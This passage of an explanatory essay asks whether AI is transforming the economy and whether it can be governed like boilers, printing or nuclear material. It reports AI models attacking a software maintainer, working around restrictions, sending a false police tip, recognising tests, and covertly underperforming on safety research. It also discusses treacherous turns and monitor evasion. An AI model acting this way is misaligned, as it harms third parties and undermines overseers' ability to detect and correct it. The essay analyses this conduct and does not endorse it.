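- The stock of capital is rising relative to yearly output.
- Computers and software make up a rising share of that capital.
- Official statistics miss a rising amount of productivity growth.

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The Stanford economists kept the second, third and fifth signs for their Transformation Tracker. They dropped the first and last because nobody can measure them reliably and regularly. They dropped the fourth, a ratio, because it could move either way. It might rise if companies install a lot of machinery before output responds, but it would fall in a fully automated economy, where each machine would eventually produce more. They added other indicators, such as interest rates and electricity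 generation, to make twelve for the American economy.

To judge whether an indicator is unusual, they fit a straight-line trend to its history, typically from 1997 to 2019, allowing for the way one year's deviation carries over into the next. They then simulate many possible paths after 2019 around a flat line set at the trend's 2010 level, and compare the indicator's actual average over the past year with the simulated averages. They count a result at or above the 95th percentile as strong evidence of transformation, one from the 80th to the 95th as mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th as evidence against it.

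| Result on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence (2) | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence (4) | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral (6) | Growth in output, in output per hour, in overall productivity and in energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |
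| Contradictory (0) | None |

By chance alone, about one in five indicators should reach the 80th percentile, or two or three of the twelve. Six did, which is suggestive, although several of them measure overlapping things. The two results labeled strong are weaker than that label implies, because the comparison holds the trend flat from 2010. Any indicator that has kept rising since then will stand out, and both of these had been rising for years before modern AI. Growth in output and productivity, the indicators that would matter most, has not changed. The Stanford economists see "no decisive evidence of transformation at present."

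Factory owners bought electric motors for decades before productivity surged in the 1920s, so AI could still have a large effect on productivity later, even though productivity is flat in 2026. Flat productivity does rule out a large effect so far.

### Five conditions for explosive growth

Some people in the AI industry expect double-digit growth soon. The economists Moll and Imas (2026) collected several of their forecasts in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* They advise readers to think about how rich a country would be after 15 years before thinking about the yearly growth rate.

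| Growth a year | Who has suggested it | Size of the economy after 15 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Roughly the present rate | 1.3 times |
| 4–5% | Moll and Imas, as a reasonable baseline | about twice |
| 10–15% | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 4 to 8 times |
| 30% | Leopold Aschenbrenner, in his essay "Situational Awareness" | 51 times |
| 100% | Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, as Moll and Imas read him | 33,000 times |

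Moll and Imas accept that explosive growth is possible. Standard theory allows it, and they say a slightly extended version of Solow's model is enough to produce it. Growth in that model normally slows because each extra machine adds less when there is nobody left to operate it. This limit disappears if machines can operate other machines.

Suppose that $100 of machinery makes $50 of goods a year without any workers, that the owners invest 30% of that output in new machinery, and that 5% of the machinery wears out each year. The stock then grows by $15 minus $5, or 10% a year, as long as these numbers hold. If better technology raises yearly output to $100 for each $100 of machinery, growth rises to 25%.

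In practice, they argue, five assumptions all have to hold:

1. Automation spreads fast and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever has become automated.
3. Someone can afford to buy the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the value.
5. Technology itself improves explosively because AI automates research.

Rapid growth in automated goods may add less to total growth over time, because their share of spending can shrink. Growth in total output is roughly the sum of each part's growth multiplied by its share of spending. If automated goods grow by 30% a year and make up half of spending, they add 15 percentage points to growth. But as they become cheap, people may spend a larger share of their money on things that remain scarce, such as land or a human teacher. Once automated goods are only a tenth of spending,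 the same 30% adds three points. This happened with farming, as food became plentiful and its share of spending shrank.

The claim that all five assumptions must hold may be slightly too strong. The machinery in the example grew by 10% a year with no change in technology, so the fifth assumption seems necessary only for growth to keep accelerating. The assumptions also aren't independent, since AI that automated research would probably speed up automation elsewhere. Even so, the list explains why AI's capabilities could grow explosively without output doing the same.

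Moll and Imas have bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. The bet is safer than the argument in their article, where they call growth rates above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Growth of 12% in 2032 would contradict that argument, but they would still win the bet.

They also write that the explosion in AI's capabilities is "already happening", which is close to Clark's announcement that the singularity has begun. For example, Clark told the IMF that AI had helped to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and to design viruses from scratch, and that it could increasingly run laboratory equipment remotely. He said that for half a century countries had needed more and more researchers to produce new ideas, and that AI might reverse this. He set no threshold for economic growth.

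Clark and the Stanford economists can therefore both be right, because he is talking about the pace of discovery and they are measuring the economy. His examples are strong evidence that AI can do frontier research, but weaker evidence that science as a whole has sped up, because a drug that AI designs in a week still has to go through years of trials.

### Young workers and the pace of absorption

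If AI were overwhelming labour markets within months, young people in office jobs would probably be among the first to suffer, because employers can stop hiring beginners more easily than they can dismiss experienced staff. Three studies from 2026 disagree about whether this is happening.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford reported in August that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In October the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but found no clear fall in the total number employed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a wider slump.

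The Canadian result is a reason not to blame AI for every missing job, but it does not refute the other two results, which both show a difference between exposed work and other work. That difference might have another cause, such as technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic, since many of the most exposed jobs are in software.

The damage may be limited partly because AI still does whole jobs badly. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

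Four years after ChatGPT's release, AI has not overwhelmed labour markets, so by Makrehchi's test the historical pattern still holds. But his test applies to the labour market as a whole. Average British wages rose slowly during the decades when handloom weavers lost most of their income, so a test based on the average would have missed the weavers' losses.

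## Whether AI lacks the conditions that made earlier technologies governable

Makrehchi's governance test is whether audits, testing and incident reports reliably reduce the harm that AI does. Nobody yet has enough years of data to tell, but researchers can check whether AI still meets the conditions that made earlier controls work. If a condition is only weaker for AI than it was for boilers or printing, AI differs from them in degree, and more inspectors or faster laws might make up the difference. AI differs in kind only if it lacks a condition that every earlier method of control depended on.

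| Condition | A control that relied on it | A control that did without it |
|---|---|---|
| Society survives the failures | Boiler codes | Gene-splicing rules, which came before any failure |
| People can see the harm and trace its cause | Limits on nuclear fallout | Gene-splicing rules, which rested on a suspected risk |
| The technology needs a scarce input | Inspection of uranium and plutonium | Copyright and libel law |
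| People have time to respond | Factory acts | Safety switches inside nuclear bombs |
| The technology does not act on its own | All of them | None |

Only the last condition held in every earlier case. Even an altered microbe, which could have spread without anyone's orders, could not have taken account of an inspector's plans. AI could therefore lack any one of the other four conditions and still have a precedent, although a technology that lacked several at once would be harder to govern than any in the table.

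### AI as normal technology

The best-known argument that AI differs from earlier technologies in degree rather than in kind is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society profoundly but remained tools. They reject the idea that AI is like a separate species and argue that people can stay in control of it without "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs".

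"AI as Normal Technology" divides technological change into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. The last stage takes decades, as it did when factory owners switched to electric motors. Most benefits and harms appear only when people put AI to use, so a breakthrough in a laboratory need not bring an equally sudden change in society. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

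They recommend resilience against catastrophic risks, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Email filters, for example, catch fraudulent messages whichever tool the criminal used, while a ban on AI that writes persuasive emails would also block honest ones. In slides summarising the essay, Narayanan judged preparations for catastrophic risks to be "on track".

The main published rebuttal is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. The rebuttal argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to hospitals, which rarely use modern AI to predict sepsis. But many doctors started using AI without waiting for their hospitals, and the rebuttal cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

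Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that such figures mix trivial uses with serious ones. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

A more damaging objection is that slow adoption by hospitals hardly matters if AI companies benefit from AI first. These companies face little regulation and can use a new model as soon as they have trained it. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, is consistent with this. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main limits on AI's power are outside the system. However fast a model improves its own design, a new drug still has to go through clinical trials. This reply is more convincing for medicine than for harms that need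 no trial, such as cyberattacks.

Two of their predictions are now close to failing. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. In a summer comparison, a team of ten professionals still led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

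Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests of this kind because people often give to charity willingly. The result therefore doesn't strictly refute their prediction, but AI's advantage over professionals is larger than a reader of their essay would have expected.

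They have since changed their emphasis. In a footnote to the 2025 guide, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break of that kind. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improvement. They now write that adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change", and that resilience is the most neglected defence. This is much less relaxed than "on track", although they still expect organisations to change more slowly than the technology.

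### Failures that society can survive

Humanity has survived every AI failure so far, and most of those failures have done little damage. Some argue that this could change with systems more capable than people at nearly everything, including strategy and deception.

Bostrom described the problem in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a "treacherous turn". An AI system whose goals conflict with its developers' has a reason to behave well only while they can still switch it off. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute built a longer argument on this idea in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model scores well, rather than writing its goals directly, so the result may pursue something nobody intended. They can test and correct it only while it is too weak to overpower them, and if it misbehaves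 once it is strong enough, nobody will be left to correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to building a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach after launch.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether failures are survivable. Suppose a monitor has an independent 99% chance of catching each dangerous action. In a thousand attempts, about ten get through. If each does limited damage, engineers can learn from these accidents and build a better monitor. If any one of them would be fatal, the chance of surviving all thousand attempts is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

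Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nobody would give an untested system that much power. It would first have to work reliably in less important jobs, where a system that misread its instructions would fail. They call deception "a mere engineering problem". Their argument is strong for incompetent systems, whose failures would show up early, but weaker for a system that can detect when it is being tested, which could pass every trial and still behave differently later.

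Tests from 2026 show why this question is hard to settle. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario with other models and described the work in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so they may have become better behaved or better at recognising tests.

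The argument that a first failure could be final assumes that AI will become able to overpower everyone who might stop it, and that good behaviour before then is poor evidence about behaviour afterwards. Nobody has established either claim, though the second now has some support. The AI Futures Project takes a middle position, in which monitoring and other controls work on systems near human level and give people time to find something better.

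A catastrophe might happen even if AI obeys its users. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, argues that the most concrete danger is an engineered disease, because AI only has to reduce the skill that a human attacker needs. A hostile AI would be new, but Bostrom had already used home-made nuclear bombs to illustrate the danger of a small group with a terrible weapon.

### Harm that people can see

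AI's failures can be much harder to notice than a burst boiler, and developers often cannot explain why a model did what it did. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) objects to the comparison with electricity and the internet for this reason, calling AI "far more unknowable". Narayanan and Kapoor reply that powerful technologies, including cars and social media, have always had unpredictable social effects. They admit that AI companions and the delusions that some chatbot users developed surprised most observers, and conclude that governments should get better at reacting to harm because they cannot rely on predicting it.

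Governments can react only to what somebody has noticed. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

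Two months is much shorter than the decades Parliament spent on child labour, but it is a long time for a system that can visit thousands of websites in a day. The delay shows that Anthropic was not watching closely enough to notice a false police report as it happened. However, the company could reconstruct what the model had done from its records, which engineers could rarely do after a boiler exploded.

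Some harm may also look like ordinary bad work. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI reported in November that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of graded items when a coding task was described as safety research, and about 16% when a matching task was described as capabilities research. The model did not say it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. Staff had noticed the model abandoning working solutions, and the company found the gap by comparing matched tasks.

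In both cases the developer found the problem and chose to publish it. The harm was visible mainly to the company with the most to lose from reporting it. AI meets the condition of visible harm less well than boilers did, because the victims of boilers could tell that something had gone wrong without seeing the owner's records.

### Scarce inputs

Nuclear inspection depends on the material being scarce, but Makrehchi notes that AI models spread easily once somebody releases the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He doubts that treaties like those for nuclear arms could keep up, and wants governance that operates at "software speed".

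Narayanan and Kapoor agree with him that AI lacks a bottleneck. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they point out that the main techniques are public and that rivals can match the best models within months. They think export controls on chips can delay the spread of dangerous abilities somewhat, but a government trying to prevent it would have to restrict downloadable models, then ordinary online access, and perhaps the movement of researchers. A single cheaper training method could still make all these restrictions ineffective.

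Recent measurements support them. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous on the day of its release, defenders may have three to seven months before anyone can download a similar model, which nobody can then recall.

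Developers can still weaken some abilities before release. Moonshot left material on cyberattacks out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which reduced its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model scored 33%, so general progress added far more hacking ability than the filtering removed.

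Kapoor and Narayanan would rather protect the targets of attacks. Attackers who want to make a disease need materials, equipment and practical skill, so companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders whether or not a customer used AI. In computer security, programs that find flaws automatically have outperformed people for years. Anyone can download these programs, and defenders used them to repair their own systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the early internet went through a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI.

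Training a leading AI model still takes large numbers of scarce chips, but copying a finished one takes only common equipment. Printing was much the same, since presses were expensive but pamphlets were easy to reprint. Officials could enforce copyright and libel law without controlling any scarce material, as long as they could find the publisher, so in this respect AI differs from printing only in degree. AI differs much more from nuclear weapons, which is a reason to doubt plans to control it the way governments control uranium.

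### Enough time to respond

Parliament took 31 years to protect children in cotton mills, and Congress took 28 to make steamboat inspection work. If AI spreads over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, legislatures will have about as long to regulate it. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) reports that people are adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

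But slow adoption protects people from only some harms. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's view of jobs but was far more worried about computer security and biology. In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan granted that attackers can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. A criminal needs only a working model and a target, so he can attack during the years an office takes to reorganise its work around AI. Their case against rapid mass unemployment therefore does not show that governments have decades to prepare for attacks.

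People could also make more time by slowing development. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, wrote that a slowdown would probably be good if it were possible, but that no coordinated, global one exists. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause was a small test of whether a company can stop. According to OpenAI's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

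The pause shows that a leading company can stop its most valuable work and use the time to change how it operates. It lasted 11 days and applied only to OpenAI. The gene-splicing pause of 1974 lasted seven months and covered laboratories everywhere, but the scientists who complied with it had much less money at stake.

### A technology that acts without orders

Every earlier control depended on the technology not resisting it. Boilers could not hide their cracks from inspectors, and plutonium could not move itself out of a storeroom. An AI agent can take steps that nobody asked for, and may respond to the controls on it. No person ordered the false police tip or the attack on the software project.

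The AI Futures Project compares the difference to that between computer security and espionage. An ordinary company can assume that its email filter is not working against it, but an intelligence service has to consider whether its own staff are working for the enemy, and good passwords will not help it find out. The project argues that if AI systems become capable opponents, restraining them will not be enough, and developers will have to make sure that the systems do not have the goal of causing harm.

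Narayanan argues that people decide how much independence to give a machine. In his 2026 lecture he compared future office workers to crane operators, who let the machine do the lifting but control where the load goes. He also argued that a world in which AI owned companies and dismissed staff would be a disaster for human dignity and democracy even if the AI meant well, so people should refuse to deploy it that way. He also expects unreliability to hold automation back. His team found that the reliability of leading agents rose by only five to ten percentage points over about two years, while their accuracy rose dramatically.

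Deployment choices matter. The UK institute had left internet access on and safeguards off when Mythos 5 attacked the software project, and Anthropic has since suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. But competition affects those choices. In 2025 an update led Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler" and post abuse for hours. The company took it down briefly and then restored it, and according to the AI Futures Project, millions of people kept asking it factual questions. That is some evidence against the theory that companies will hold back unreliable AI because releasing it makes no business sense.

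On the strict definition, independent action is the one difference in kind between AI and the technologies in the earlier cases. None of those technologies acted independently. AI systems now do, but there is no evidence that they have become uncontrollable. So far, people have been able to detect and stop these actions, and no published incident shows a model defeating a determined effort to shut it down.

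### Present rules beside the historical ones

Governments and companies already have a version of most of the older mechanisms, although few of them are compulsory.

| Earlier mechanism | Nearest AI equivalent in December 2026 | Is it binding? | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' own rules for gene splicing | Company safety frameworks | Largely voluntary | That a company will stop when stopping is very costly |
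| Steamboat inspectors | Outside auditors under the White House accord | Voluntary | That auditors can refuse approval |
| Factory acts | The EU's AI Act | Yes, in the EU | That it reduces harm |
| Air-crash investigation | Companies' incident reports and outside reviews | Mostly voluntary | That companies report their worst cases |
| Inspection of nuclear material | None | No | What inspectors would count |

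A safety framework is a company's written promise to add safeguards when its models reach certain levels of danger. The company usually decides whether a model has reached those levels. Outside review can correct that judgement. METR said in November that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI research was speeding up. But METR saw the internal data only because Anthropic let it, and Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could see.

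On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. These steps carry out a voluntary accord that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The accord is closer to the American steamboat law of 1838, which also let owners pay their inspectors, than to the stricter law of 1852. It may still be useful as a first draft if Congress improves it faster than it improved the 1838 law.

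The EU has gone furthest towards binding rules. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover, though models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026, but in late 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. It is too early to measure the Act's effects. The Commission's preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements suggests that companies can file risk assessments for years without reducing the risk.

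No binding international agreement lets inspectors verify what AI developers in other countries are doing. Large data centres are the closest equivalent to a uranium enrichment plant, because they are hard to hide and use enormous amounts of electricity. An inspector could count the chips in one, but would also need to know what the chips were computing, much as nuclear inspectors must know what a legal reactor is used for. Chip counts also become less informative every year as training methods improve.

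### When expectation causes the upheaval

All these rules are based on the assumption that AI itself is the source of the disruption. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that the expectation of advanced AI could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives. The paper defines a *social singularity* as the point at which responses to an expected technological singularity become powerful enough to redirect the development, use or governance of AI. Protests and slow regulation do not count unless they have that effect.

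Belief in an approaching singularity could affect whether it happens, much as a sound bank can fail because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. The belief could lead governments to race towards a singularity, or lead the public to stop it, which would make the prediction false. Jedlička argues against scenarios in which AI gradually takes over work, culture and government while people do nothing. He thinks those who lose will organise, and may do so better than earlier workers did, because many of them will be skilled professionals. People whose income depends on AI could form an opposing bloc. He adds that societies' past success in correcting themselves does not guarantee future success, because the record is subject to survivorship bias.

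His historical examples do not quite fit his idea. The Luddites and the farm labourers of 1830 attacked machines that employers had already installed, so they were reacting to experience. The Manhattan Project is a better precedent because the United States built the bomb partly out of fear that Germany would build one first, and Germany never came close.

Some events of autumn 2026 fit the theory better than others. On 3 November American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* reported that opponents complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution. These are ordinary complaints about an industry's present effects. The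 eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October likewise accused it of harm that had already happened, including to children.

A lawsuit filed on 12 November is much closer to what Jedlička describes. Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court to block five companies from further developing their most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* reports that the groups cited company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. The suit is based on expected harm, but it has not yet changed what any company builds.

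Expectations can also speed up AI. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) describes how safety fears came to dominate the policy debate in September, after a security incident and a researcher's public resignation. The same month, Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Sinha thinks panic and hype both distract from regulating existing systems. The accord, which Trump and the companies signed a week after the speech, may be the clearest case so far of expected danger leading to new rules, though real incidents had also alarmed people by then.

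Jedlička's claim is hard to disprove because he gives no measure of how far AI's course must change or how much of the change must come from expectation. This matters because ballot measures against data centres could slow AI more than any lawsuit about human extinction if enough towns passed them. If the towns did so because of their electricity bills, the slowdown would not be a social singularity by his definition.
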